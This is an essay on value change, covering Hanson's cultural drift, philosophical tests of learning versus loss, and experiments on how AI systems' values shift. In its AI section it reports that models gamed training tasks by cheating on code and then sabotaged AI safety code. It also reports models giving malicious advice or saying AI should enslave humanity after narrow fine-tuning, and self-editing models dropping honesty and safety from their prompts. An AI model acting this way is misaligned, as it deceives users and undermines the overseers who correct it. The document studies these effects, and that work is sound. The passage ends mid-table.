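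A broader criticism is that neighbouring places tend to be alike in many ways, so 165 countries provide much less evidence than 165 independent cases would. Any two things that vary smoothly across a map, such as old farming methods and modern employment, can appear strongly related by chance. In 2019 the economist Morgan Kelly examined more than twenty persistence studies and found that random patterns in which nearby places resembled one another could often predict the modern outcome as well as the historical cause did.

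Studies that compare close neighbours are less exposed to this problem, which is a reason to trust the results on German towns more than a comparison of whole continents. Ploughing varies little within Europe or within sub-Saharan Africa, so Alesina and colleagues also compared people within countries and even within districts, and found the same pattern. But studies of this kind usually provide little evidence about the centuries in between. A difference that shows up in 1349 and again in the 1920s may have lasted throughout, or something about the towns may have produced it twice. Voigtländer and Voth found no clear differences in wealth, industry or growth that would explain a repeat, but they can't rule out causes they didn't measure.

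### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks modern culture is changing in ways that will eventually destroy it. By "cultural drift" he means change that isn't guided by what helps a culture survive, whereas value drift is change that people wouldn't endorse. A society whose members are all happy to have one child each might show the first without the second. The essay *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk he gave in 2024. Together with his later writing, the argument runs roughly as follows:

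1. Many norms belong to a whole culture, so individuals can't easily try out alternatives. Harmful norms disappear mainly when the cultures that have them lose out to others.
2. This kind of selection needs many different cultures. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and the world's elites now largely share a single culture.
3. It also needs some cultures to fail. With less famine, disease and war, they seldom do.
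4. Meanwhile, culture changes faster than before, partly because people admire activists who campaign for new values.
5. People now inherit more abstract values, which are harder to copy accurately.
6. With so little to hold values near what helps a culture survive, they tend to move away from it.

Family life shows the first step most clearly. A woman who wants to marry at twenty and have six children will struggle if universities, employers and potential husbands all expect her to wait. She can't test whether a society where people marry early would do better, because the rest of society would have to join her.

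*Abstraction Worsens Drift* explains the fifth step. A child can learn a ritual by watching it, but to learn an abstract value such as respect, she has to work out what her parents' actions have in common, and her brother may come to a different conclusion. Hanson grants that such errors may cancel out when many people learn independently from different examples. But he points out that much of culture spreads through a few famous films, songs and historical events, so many people can make the same mistake and shift the average. He also accepts that abstract values are more useful in a fast-changing world, and that drift might have been worse without them.

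Hanson sees falling birth rates as the main sign that the culture has become maladaptive. He expects the world's population to shrink for several centuries, with very little innovation, while groups with large families, such as the Amish and Mennonites, come to dominate.

### Is it drift, and is it bad?

In biology, drift means random change, but the changes in the World Values Survey look directed. If national values changed at random, rich Western countries wouldn't nearly all have become more tolerant of divorce and homosexuality. This weakens the case for copying errors as the main cause but leaves much of Hanson's argument intact, because a steady push towards smaller families would harm a culture's chances of survival more quickly than random change would.

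The survey also casts some doubt on Hanson's second step, since countries have moved apart on most of the 40 questions. In reply to similar points, he has said that recent differences between groups are much shallower than past ones. That is plausible if we compare Australia and Pakistan today with two isolated societies a thousand years ago, but we can't test it with the survey, which began only in 1981.

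His first step may be too strong as well. In most countries, people abandoned or outlawed slavery, and the culture that had practised it usually survived. Cultures can also borrow from more successful neighbours, and migrants can choose which culture to join. This kind of correction works best when people can see which norm does better, and less well for norms whose harms appear only after a century.

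Another objection is that surviving doesn't make a value good. Some towns passed down the habit of persecuting Jews for centuries, and that didn't make it right. A reader of *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether drift might be an improvement, since people in 1500 would have been horrified to see women voting. We can't judge whether such changes are moral progress by how many descendants a culture leaves.

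*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. If the Amish replaced liberal Western culture, selection would be working as Hanson says it does in healthy evolution. Yet in his talk Hanson laments the loss of innovation and liberal attitudes, which matter to people inside the culture he says he is viewing from outside.

Hanson answered that people value things about their culture that would disappear if a very different one replaced it. He wrote that Romans who loved their culture should have wanted to stop Christian culture from replacing it. He takes the outside view only to show people that they are in danger. He added that the fall of a worldwide culture would do damage almost everywhere. Elsewhere he has argued that people with any long-term goals for their descendants need to behave adaptively, because otherwise they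 will have no descendants.

This is a reasonable reply, but it makes survival a means to other ends. A liberal who accepts it has to ask how much liberalism she would give up to save the rest. If the only way to raise birth rates were to bring back strict religion and push women out of paid work, her culture might survive without much of what she wanted to save.

### Projecting birth rates

The forecast also depends on today's trends continuing for centuries. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America. If they doubled every twenty years, as Hanson says they do, they would number 8 billion in about 290 years. If they grew by only 40 per cent every twenty years, perhaps because more of their children left, it would take about 590 years. Long before then, they would run short of cheap farmland and have to live differently, which might change how many children they wanted.

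Critics of the talk suggest that a growing Amish population might split into stricter and more liberal groups, or that birth rates elsewhere might recover. Past trends have reversed. At 1957 birth rates, an American woman would have had about 3.7 children, but at 1976 rates she would have had about 1.7. Projecting either figure for three centuries would have given an absurd result.

Hanson defends the link between population and innovation, saying that the best models and data show innovation falling as population falls. He says he called his forecast about the Amish a straightforward projection of current trends to signal that it was naive. He doesn't consider it very likely, but thinks it more likely than any other equally detailed scenario. Even if that is true, we may learn little from it, because the most likely of a hundred possible futures might have only a 5 per cent chance.

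## When is a change of values a loss and when is it learning?

Hanson judges a culture by whether it survives, but a culture can survive with worse values or die out with better ones. We can judge a change of values in at least four other ways, which often give different results. We can ask whether the people who held the old values would have approved of it, whether the people who hold the new ones do approve, or whether they would approve after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully. We can also look at how the change came about, since a view reached through evidence and argument seems more trustworthy than one picked up from propaganda.

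### A society that gives up slavery

South Carolina left the United States in December 1860, largely to protect slavery. Today hardly anyone there would defend slavery. Most people would call this change a clear case of learning, so it is a good check on the tests for telling learning from loss.

The slave-owners of 1860 would have been appalled by the change, and so would most other white people in the state. But about 57 per cent of the state's people were enslaved, and presumably nearly all of them would have welcomed abolition. So whether the earlier society would have approved depends on whose values we count as that society's.

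Later approval is easier to establish. South Carolinians today are glad that slavery is gone, but if the South had won the Civil War, white people there might have grown up just as glad that slavery had survived.

Many of slavery's defenders might have changed their minds on reflection, because they relied on false claims, for example that enslaved people were content or couldn't look after themselves. But a planter who knew all the facts and cared only about his family's wealth might still have approved of slavery.

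White South Carolinians came to reject slavery only partly through argument. Abolitionists offered arguments and first-hand testimony, such as the autobiography that Frederick Douglass published in 1845 after escaping from slavery. Little of this reached white South Carolinians, and in 1835 a mob in Charleston burned abolitionist mail. Slavery ended there because the Union army won the war, and a military victory isn't evidence that slavery is wrong. Later generations came to reject slavery partly because of arguments and partly because they had never lived with it.

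Values could also change in the other direction, if a government that wanted cheap labour used propaganda to persuade its citizens to enslave a minority.

| Test | Coming to reject slavery | Coming to accept slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the earlier society | no from owners, yes from the enslaved | no |
| Approval by the later society | yes | yes from owners, no from the enslaved |
| Approval on reflection | probably | probably not |
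| Sound process | partly | no |

If we consult only the slave-owners and their successors in the first case, and only the majority in the second, both changes fail the test of earlier approval and pass that of later approval.

### The Russian and his wife

Some people try to give their earlier values authority over their later ones. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

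In an example of Derek Parfit's, a young Russian with socialist ideals plans to give away the land he will inherit, and his wife promises to hold him to the plan even if he later changes his mind. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to release him from the plan. Normally the person who received a promise can waive it, as long as he is in his right mind. Someone who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes can't cancel the promise during a craving, because addiction clouds his judgment, but the older Russian is in his right mind. Parfit thinks the wife might still feel bound. In his view, being the same person over time consists of connections such as memory, intention and character, which can be strong or weak. She may therefore see the older man as a later self of the man she married, and believe that only the young man, to whom she made the promise, could release her from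 it.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that this reasoning undermines itself. If the older man is in effect someone else, the young man had no right to give away the older man's land. Twenty years have presumably changed the wife too, so by the same reasoning she is no longer the person who promised. She may not even be his wife any more, since marriage is also a promise and ends when a spouse dies. If enough of the young man survives for the marriage to last, the older man may also retain some right to release her from her promise.

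Even if the promise binds her, that doesn't show that the young man's values were better. Suppose a young landowner in 1830 believes in serfdom and worries that his views may soften, so he makes his wife promise never to let him free his serfs. Twenty years of marriage would give her the same reasons to refuse him, but most of us would want her to break her promise. We probably sympathize with the socialist's wife largely because we sympathize with the peasants. In a later version of the story, which Beck quotes, the young man calls his older self "corrupted", which assumes that the change is for the worse.

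### Weighing the selves

Instead of choosing between the young man and the old one, we could take account of both. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew compares a person's past, present and future selves to a group of people who have to make a decision together. Each self gives every option a value, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted total:

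total = Σ (weight of a self × value that self gives the option)

Suppose the young Russian rates giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while the older one rates giving it away at 0 and keeping it at 8. With equal weights, giving it away wins by 5 to 4. But if whichever self is deciding gets 60 per cent of the weight, the two selves disagree. The young man favours giving the land away, by 6 to 3.2, and signs the document. The older man favours keeping it, by 4.8 to 4, and asks his wife to revoke the document. Both can follow Pettigrew's rule and still disagree because they use different weights. If they used the same weights, the land would go to the peasants whenever the young self had more than 8/18 of the weight, or about 44 per cent.

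Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires one particular set of weights. His method also needs a common scale for the two selves, because a cynic's 8 may stand for a milder feeling than an idealist's 8. Economists face the same problem when they compare two people's welfare.

The method works well when the selves have different tastes. A woman who loves cities now but expects to prefer quiet in old age might sensibly buy a house in a small town. It works less well when someone thinks that one of their selves is wrong. A former slave-owner who has come to see slavery as evil has no reason to give his younger self's values 40 per cent of the weight in deciding whether to buy another slave.

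### Choosing what you can't yet judge

Approval by the earlier self also means little if she doesn't know what she is approving. The philosopher L. A. Paul illustrates this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014) with someone who has the chance to become a vampire. All her friends who have done it say life is wonderful and she can't understand until she tries it. To choose in the usual way, she would estimate how good each outcome would be for her and how likely it is. But she can't estimate how good being a vampire would be, because she can't know what it is like until she is one, and by then she will care about different things. Paul thinks many real decisions, such as whether to have a first child, are like this.

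In Paul's example, a woman deciding whether to become a vampire can learn from her friends how many vampires are happy, but those friends have all been through the change. If she relies on her present values, she ignores what she will care about for the rest of her life, but if she relies on her later ones, she judges the change by values it would give her. Paul suggests she ask herself whether she wants to discover what that life would be like. This may help someone deciding whether to have a child, but it doesn't distinguish learning from loss, since Gandhi could be curious about what it is like to be a murderer.

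In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard replies that people seldom change their values in a single leap. She gives the example of a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet hear what is good about a symphony, but she suspects she is missing something. When she gets bored, she blames her listening rather than the music and tries again. Callard calls the student's reason for listening "proleptic". A person acts on a proleptic reason when she partly grasps a value and hopes to grasp it better. If the student wanted only a good grade, she would have no reason to keep listening after the exam.

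This kind of change isn't drift, because the student is trying to bring it about. The law graduate, by contrast, came to enjoy winning for large companies without ever having tried to. A planter who suspected he was blind to something about the people he owned could also have set out to understand it, without yet believing that slavery was wrong.

It is unclear how often people set out to change their values. On Minds Almost Meeting, Callard's podcast with Hanson, one of the hosts says that we don't usually plan to change our values when we make big choices in life. A man may choose a career for the money and only later come to appreciate much else about it.

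Callard's account also covers some changes for the worse. A recruit to a violent sect may feel that he is missing something, blame himself for his doubts and keep going to meetings until the doubts fade. He has tried as hard as the music student, and the two efforts may feel the same.

### Why later approval proves little

The recruit will probably be grateful to the sect, just as the student will be grateful for her class. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that nearly everyone is glad that whatever formed their values didn't give them different ones. If we created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that nobody had stopped us.

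Approval is useful evidence only if people give it more often after good changes than after bad ones. Suppose that 95 per cent of people approve of a good change in their values afterwards, and 80 per cent approve of a bad one. If a change is as likely to be good as bad, someone's approval should raise our confidence that it is good from 50 per cent to only 95/(95 + 80), or about 54 per cent. Regret would be stronger evidence. By the same figures, 5 per cent regret a good change and 20 per cent regret a bad one, so someone's regret should make us 80 per cent confident that the change was bad.

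People also tend to approve of what they have chosen because they chose it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. This happened most often when their preferences had been weak or uncertain, as they usually are before a decision of the kind Paul describes.

### The argument from the Greeks

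Hanson invites us to be glad that the ancient Greeks didn't try to make us more like them, and to show our descendants the same restraint. Carlsmith answers that what matters is whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they hadn't made our values more like theirs, rather than whether we are.

Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature. Carlsmith describes a traditional view on which someone could explain to Aristotle why this is wrong and persuade him. If that is right, Aristotle would have made a mistake by his own standards if he had stopped later generations from abolishing slavery.

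Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he thinks values changed mainly through competition, chance, and economic and technological change, with reasoning playing little part. Carlsmith says that if the Greeks would still be horrified by our values after full reflection, then following their example means accepting a future that would horrify us in the same way. But he suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified they would be.

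Even if Hanson is right about the causes, Aristotle might still have endorsed the result. Aristotle wrote that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves. Suppose that machines weakened slavery by making forced labour less profitable, and that people only then began to listen to the arguments against it. Their change of view would have had an economic cause, but the arguments could still have been good, and Aristotle could have found them convincing.

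### Reflection that never settles

Judging values by reflection has the advantage of allowing for mistakes in both directions. The earlier person may disapprove of the change out of ignorance, and the later one may approve only because she can no longer appreciate what she has lost. But nobody has ever learned all the relevant facts and thought them through, so we have to guess what someone who had done so would conclude.

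In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel questioned whether anyone could be fully informed about the lives open to her. To know what it is like to live in a closed religious community without ever having known anything else, she would have to forget everything else she knew, and then she couldn't compare that life with the others.

The order in which a person hears arguments may also affect which values she ends up with. Suppose a woman rates the importance of animal suffering at 50 out of 100. One argument moves her rating halfway from its current value to 100, and another moves it halfway to 0. If she hears the argument for animals first, her rating rises to 75 and then falls to 37.5. If she hears it second, her rating falls to 25 and then rises to 62.5. Someone who weighs evidence about facts by the rules of probability reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in, but there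 are no agreed rules of this kind for deciding what to value.

If we let her choose the order, her choice might depend on which book she had read that week. We also can't ask which order she would choose after ideal reflection, because we are still trying to decide what ideal reflection is. Whichever order she follows, she may well end up convinced that it was the right one.

The order in which people encounter facts and arguments matters little if nearly every reasonable order leads to the same conclusion. For example, it is hard to think of a sequence of true facts and honest arguments that would persuade most people today to bring back slavery. But the order may affect how much weight a person gives animals, and there may be no single answer that the person would reach on reflection.

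Long reflection can also cause the problem it is meant to solve. Some plans for safe AI would base important decisions on what a person would conclude after thinking for ten thousand years. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks that letting a copy of himself reflect on morality for that long would very likely cause value drift. He would feel much safer if ten copies each spent a week trying to prove or disprove ten theorems. Both tasks involve a lot of thinking, but only reflecting on morality is likely to change the thinker's values. Armstrong suggests looking at how long the thinking lasts, what kind of problem it concerns and how much information comes out at the end.

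One reader asked why the copy couldn't spend its first few years working out how to protect itself from drift. Armstrong replied that he would expect to fail with only the resources inside the simulation, though other people might help keep him steady. He compared the plan to locking researchers in a house without internet for ten years. Real researchers constantly meet colleagues and critics who don't share their assumptions. Another reader proposed copying a small town instead of a lone thinker, with at least thirty people and preferably a few hundred, including friends and family.

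A town of copies would be less lonely, but their values could still drift together. Even random changes add up over ten thousand years unless something corrects them, so the copies would need something to check their values against, such as a record of the original ones. But if they always had to return to their original values, they could never learn that those values were mistaken.

### Discovery or endorsement

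How much authority reflection has depends partly on what makes a value right. Moral realists think some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. For them, a society that turns against slavery can discover something that was true all along, as astronomers discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun. On this view, reflection is a way of finding the truth, but it can fail. A slave-owner who knew all the facts, thought carefully and still approved of slavery would be wrong.

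Subjectivists think that what is valuable for someone depends on her own attitudes, or on the attitudes she would have after suitable reflection. On this view, learning means correcting her factual mistakes, noticing that some of her values conflict, or finding out what she really cares about. A change that she wouldn't endorse on reflection is a loss for her. So if the slave-owner's attitudes would survive reflection, changing them would be a loss for him. A subjectivist can still oppose him and free the people he has enslaved, but can't say that he has misunderstood his own values.

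Realists and subjectivists also treat a change of mind differently. To a realist, the fact that many societies gave up slavery is at most a hint that slavery is wrong, though a stronger one if they reached that conclusion independently. Realists can't assume that later views are closer to the truth, because societies can forget moral truths as well as discover them. To a subjectivist, what other societies concluded matters only if the people whose values are in question would care about it.

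### Values that evolution explains

Some philosophers think that we should distrust certain values because of where they came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with a case inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. (One species does in fact grow wild there.)

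Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the claim that natural selection favored our values because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If selection would have favored these values whether or not they were correct, then the fact that we find them convincing is no evidence that they are.

Local arguments of this kind target particular values. Philosophers have used them against the wish to see wrongdoers suffer, the belief that human interests count for more than those of other animals, and egoism. Someone who accepted all these arguments would have to revise her outlook more drastically than most converts. Her earlier self might well object, even though she would have reached her new values through evidence and argument.

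It is also hard to know how far to take this reasoning. If favouring our own species is suspect because it comes from tribal instincts, then loyalty to friends and family may be suspect for the same reason. Dale and Saad worry that an AI system trained to accept the first conclusion might then discard well-founded beliefs about friends and family.

Global arguments target all moral values at once. Sharon Street argues that, if moral truths exist independently of us, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for evolution to have led us to them. If this casts doubt on everything we value, we have no trusted values to correct the rest with, and we can no longer tell whether any change was learning or loss. Dale and Saad find these arguments less plausible than the local ones, partly because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs because of it.

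Street concludes that moral truths depend on our attitudes. On this view, evolution can't have led us away from an independent moral standard, because there is none, but some of our values may still be mistaken. Dale and Saad imagine a man who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If moral truth is whatever his attitudes would settle into after full reflection, and he would drop this belief on learning how it evolved, then the belief was false by his own standard.

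Debunking arguments can appeal to self-interest instead of evolution. Slave-owners had an interest in believing that slavery was good for the enslaved, and would probably have believed it whether or not it was true. But a Massachusetts factory owner who used no slave labour in his own factory could condemn slavery without losing much. If we dismiss the slave-owner's view because it suited him, we need some other reason to accept the factory owner's, such as the testimony of people who had been slaves.

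### Sound and unsound ways to change

Judging a change only by the process that produced it is appealing because the other tests require us to know what people would think on reflection, or to trust what they think now. Kanwal and Tran take this approach to the influence of AI systems on what people want. They would accept changes that leave people's values coherent, grounded in evidence and endorsed on reflection, and they want limits on manipulation. Common requirements in discussions of this kind are that people have accurate information, that nobody manipulates them and that they can object.

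Requiring accurate information rules out changes that rest on lies or mistakes, but some people reach good values through false beliefs. Suppose a planter frees everyone he has enslaved because a preacher convinces him that the world will end in a year. By the time the prophecy fails, he has spent a year working beside the people he freed and sees them as his equals. He would not have changed without the prophecy, but his new values no longer depend on it. It seems more sensible to ask whether he keeps those values once the mistake is corrected than whether a mistake helped produce them.

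Manipulation is hard to define, partly because appeals to emotion may also help people understand something. Harriet Beecher Stowe used invented characters in *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) to make readers weep over slavery, and the novel sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year. Someone who had never thought about what it meant to sell a child away from its mother may have understood slavery better after reading it.

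One way to spot manipulation is to ask whether the same method would have worked as well for the opposite conclusion. Defenders of slavery published more than twenty novels in reply to Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, also full of sentiment, and none had nearly as much success. This suggests her content mattered as well as her technique, although Northern readers may have been more willing to believe her. The test is also too strict. Children tend to adopt whichever religion their parents teach them, so the test would count religious upbringing in general as manipulation, and few people would agree with that.

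Avoiding emotional appeals wouldn't solve the problem either. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than how many die, though the figures are equivalent. A doctor has to use some wording, and even honest wording may influence what her patient wants.

The ability to object protects people against changes that others impose on them. Its absence counts heavily against slavery, since owners could whip or sell anyone who protested. But very young children can't meaningfully object to their upbringing, and if parents refused to shape a child's values until she could consent, she would learn them from somebody else. We could instead require that she be able to question her values as an adult. A girl whose parents teach her that women should obey their husbands may be free to object at twenty and never want to,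 and so may a girl whose parents teach her to be kind.

It may help to ask what each person knows about other ways of living and what she would lose by leaving her community. Amish communities let young people decide for themselves whether to be baptised, and the large majority choose to join. Those who decline usually keep some contact with their families. But most of the young people making this choice left school at about fourteen, and nearly everyone they love is already a member.

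## How easily do the values of AI systems shift?

A few thousand training examples can change the values an AI system expresses, sometimes on subjects the examples don't cover. These values seem to change less when systems rewrite their own instructions or talk to one another without further training. But most of the evidence comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers have studied these models' writing far more than their actions.

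### What counts as a value in a language model

A language model learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Nobody knows whether it values anything for its own sake, so researchers use "values" to mean patterns in its output. They can ask a model whether honesty matters (its stated values), see what it does when a lie would please a customer (its choices), or check how honest it is in many tasks (its behaviour across situations).

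A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. According to *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra found that models often make choices that conflict with the values they state. A model may therefore have become less honest even if it still uses the word "honesty".

Researchers in this field mostly use "drift" for any change in these patterns. Many of the changes aren't value drift in the stricter sense, because developers train models in order to change how they behave.

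### Which stage of training matters

Developers usually turn a raw language model into a chatbot in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on requests paired with good replies. In preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of replies to the same request, making it more likely to write the kind that people or another model preferred.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at intervals during both stages. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Bhatia and colleagues call the averages for each topic the model's values, though they are closer to stated opinions than to values in Schwartz's sense. The researchers acknowledge that their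 method does not distinguish economic from cultural objections to immigration.

They measure drift in two ways. Drift magnitude is the probability of a stance at the end of a stage minus its probability at the start. Drift time is

steps until the probability is near its highest or lowest point / all steps in the stage

where "near" means within the 95 per cent confidence interval.

Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability was near its peak after 9 per cent of the training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supportive answer by 15. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions on immigration.

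Preference optimisation usually had less effect. The table shows the change in support, in percentage points, after training on a popular dataset with three common methods.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as minimal to no drift, which is fair for abortion but hardly for a 27-point rise on climate change.

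The preferred and rejected replies in such datasets mostly differ in style or tone, so training on them does little to change a model's stance. To test a clearer contrast, the researchers generated supportive and opposing replies to 9,453 requests. Training the small Llama model to prefer the supportive replies raised its support for immigration by 53 points with DPO and 15 with SimPO, but not at all with PPO. Using DPO to favour the opposing replies moved the model partway towards opposition, but opposition didn't become its main stance.

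PPO penalises a model for moving away from the version it was at the start of the training stage. This works like the pull towards a set point in a self-correcting series, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. But if a developer trains a model in several rounds and measures the change in each round from the end of the previous one, the reference point moves with the model, so the penalty limits the change in each round but not the total.

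### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o on one narrow task had changed its answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Afterwards, when the subject wasn't code, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or wrote that AI should enslave humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned system acts on goals its developers don't want it to have.

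The model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers selected, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent. In the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, the researchers reported a rate of about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

The effect was much weaker when the training data contained only 500 different examples, even though the researchers repeated them to keep the amount of training the same. It almost disappeared when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. So the flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. The model may have learned to imitate an assistant that harms people without telling them.

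Other researchers soon found the same effect with different training data. Edward Turner and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports, and up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues linked the effect to internal activity associated with villainous characters, and found that further training on about 120 good examples could remove the effect.

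If so few examples can restore a model's earlier behavior, the model probably hadn't lost the values behind it. The change is more like a gambling compulsion that fades when a patient stops taking a dopamine drug than like the losses caused by frontotemporal dementia.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect on a model's actions. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, and in about 12 per cent of later tests it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research. Most of the wider misconduct disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. As with the insecure code, the effect of training depended on whether the behaviour seemed acceptable in context, as well as on the behaviour itself.

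Given these results, the amount of training is a poor guide to how much a model's values will change. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand coding examples might consider that a small, specialised change, and coding tests might not reveal problems elsewhere.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Training changes a model's behaviour by altering its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A model can also affect its own later behaviour by editing its system prompt, the instructions it reads before each conversation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt and the tools to rewrite it. In each round, the model read the current prompt, drafted another, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared itself finished. Stroganov told the models to make themselves happier in some runs and better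 in others, and gave them no goal in the rest. Most of the 54 runs had a limit of 20 rounds, but Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in more than half of every model's runs. Words for domination, deception or seeking power never appeared in the runs without a goal. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped all its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty from a later prompt after including them in an earlier one.

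It is hard to tell what such a loss means. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness, but the model may have been as helpful as before. On average, 99 per cent of prompts mentioned the user in the runs about self-improvement, but only 31 per cent did in the runs about happiness. The models may have given users less priority in the happiness runs, or they may just have written about the subject Stroganov had set.

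These figures describe the wording of the prompts. To see whether the models' answers changed too, Stroganov took pairs of consecutive prompts from the self-improvement runs and had the model answer the same question under each. The model, running on the older prompt, then judged the two answers without being told which prompt had produced which. In 20 comparisons from the GPT-4o runs, it found no consistent difference, although typically about 30 per cent of the words in each new prompt weren't in the previous one. GPT-5.1 favoured the older prompt's answer eight times and the newer prompt's three times, and seven comparisons were too close to call.

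Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that always chose well by its current goals would never adopt a successor it judged worse. GPT-5.1 apparently adopted such successors repeatedly. One likely reason is that the models relied on single test conversations and never considered that a difference might be due to chance.

The standard for these comparisons also changed from round to round, and Stroganov didn't compare GPT-4o's answers under its first prompt with those under its hundredth. Differences too small to notice in one round could therefore have added up. The judge was also picking the better answer rather than checking for a change in values.

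The models' parameters never changed, which may have kept their stated values steady. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without letting them rewrite anything. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The unchanged model seems to act like the shared prior in a chain of Bayesian learners. A model that could also retrain itself might lose this source of stability.

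### Coding agents that revise their values

An AI agent works through a task in many steps with little supervision. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 5 that each improved a program over 15 sessions. Each agent read a short statement of values at the start of every session, drawn from one of the four groups in Schwartz's circle. For example, the statement for openness to change favoured bold changes, while the one for conservation favoured proven methods.

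Liang and colleagues measured what the agents did rather than what they said they valued. On one programming contest problem, no agent with openness values used the same family of search methods as any agent with conservation values, and the openness agents scored higher. They then repeated the experiment on this problem but let the agents revise their own values in each session.

| Starting values | Average score, values fixed | Average score, agent may revise them |
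|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap in scores between openness and conservation shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000, but the values themselves may not have become more alike. In a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had grown to several times their original length and become highly specific to the task. Advice about how to solve a problem concerns means rather than ends, so agents with different values could have picked up similar methods.

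The extra text might also have overwhelmed the original values, leaving the agents to follow the model's usual habits. That would explain why both groups moved towards the scores of the agents that started without values. The researchers could test this by trying the revised statements on a new kind of problem, where advice about the old one would be of little use, but they haven't done so.

### Undoing an edit

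Restoring an agent's old instructions may not restore its old behaviour. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested this with an agent whose self-description told it to be careful and admit uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the old description but kept the memories.

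Another model rated how strongly the agent showed the new style when it faced risky decisions, such as what to do about a suspicious payment. The rating was 2.0 under the original description, 7.0 after the edit and the memories, and 5.4 once the original description was back. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

or about two thirds.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the agent could still read in its memories that its users liked fast, confident answers. The underlying model hadn't changed, and if Tallam had also deleted the memories, its input would have been exactly the same as at the start, so the edit was fully reversible in this experiment. An agent that had worked for months would be harder to reset, because deleting its memories would also delete what it had learned about its job, and people might not know which memories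 had caused the unwanted change.

In a follow-up with two other models, Tallam measured how far the meaning of their answers had moved, without relying on a judge. About 80 per cent of the shift seemed to remain after Tallam restored the old description. This time, though, the memory consisted of 50 technical questions and answers prepared in advance. Because these were unrelated to the edit, they could hardly have preserved its influence. As Tallam points out, no version of this test cleared the memory, so the result may show only that extra text changes a model's answers.

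### Simulated societies

Atif and colleagues studied whether conversation changes the values that models express. They had three models play about 1,200 characters based on real people who had answered the World Values Survey. Each character had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression. The characters discussed subjects such as the retirement age in pairs. Each had about six conversations and kept a summary of every one to use in later conversations.

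Another model judged which values the characters expressed. The strict criterion required a character to lean clearly towards its assigned side of a scale, while the lenient criterion also accepted a balanced position. The researchers measured drift by comparing each character's first two conversations with its whole history.

| Model | Matched assigned values at first (strict) | Matched at first (lenient) | Drifted (strict) | Drifted (lenient) |
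|---|---|---|---|---|
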